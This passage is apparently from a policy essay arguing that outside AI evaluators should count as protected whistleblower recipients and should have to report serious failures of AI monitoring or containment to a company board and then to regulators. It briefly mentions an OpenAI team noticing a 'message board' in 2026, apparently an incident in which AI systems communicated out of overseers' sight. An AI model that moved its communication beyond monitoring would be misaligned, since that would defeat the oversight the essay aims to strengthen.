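Neither California's SB 53 nor the US federal whistleblower bill lists outside evaluators, including those embedded in AI companies, among the recipients of a protected disclosure. An engineer who tells METR about a danger may therefore have less protection than one who tells a prosecutor, although METR would probably understand the problem faster.

The simplest remedy would be for legislators to add evaluators to these lists, at least those who have a written agreement with the company. The law should also override any confidentiality agreement that forbids such a report. The EU's whistleblower directive already allows another option, in which a company appoints an outside body to run its internal reporting channel. An evaluator could fill this role, but would then be providing a service to the company they are supposed to examine.

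#### A duty to pass on serious findings

An evaluator who keeps an employee's warning about a danger confidential can make matters worse, because the employee may believe she has done her duty and stop trying to raise the alarm. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require a verifier to alert the government only if a catastrophic risk is imminent, and most of the warning signs seen in 2026 would not have met that test. For example, when an OpenAI team noticed the message board in May, nobody could have shown that a catastrophe was imminent.

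A more useful duty would start at a lower level. It could require the evaluator to tell the board's safety committee within a few days about any serious failure of monitoring or containment, and to tell a regulator if the company had not fixed it by a set date. She would report the finding without naming the person who led her to it.

Some employees might talk less freely to an evaluator who has to report what she learns. She could reduce this problem by explaining at the start of each interview what she has to report and to whom. Employees would then know how to ask whether a strange alert was normal without setting off an investigation, and how to start one if they wanted to.
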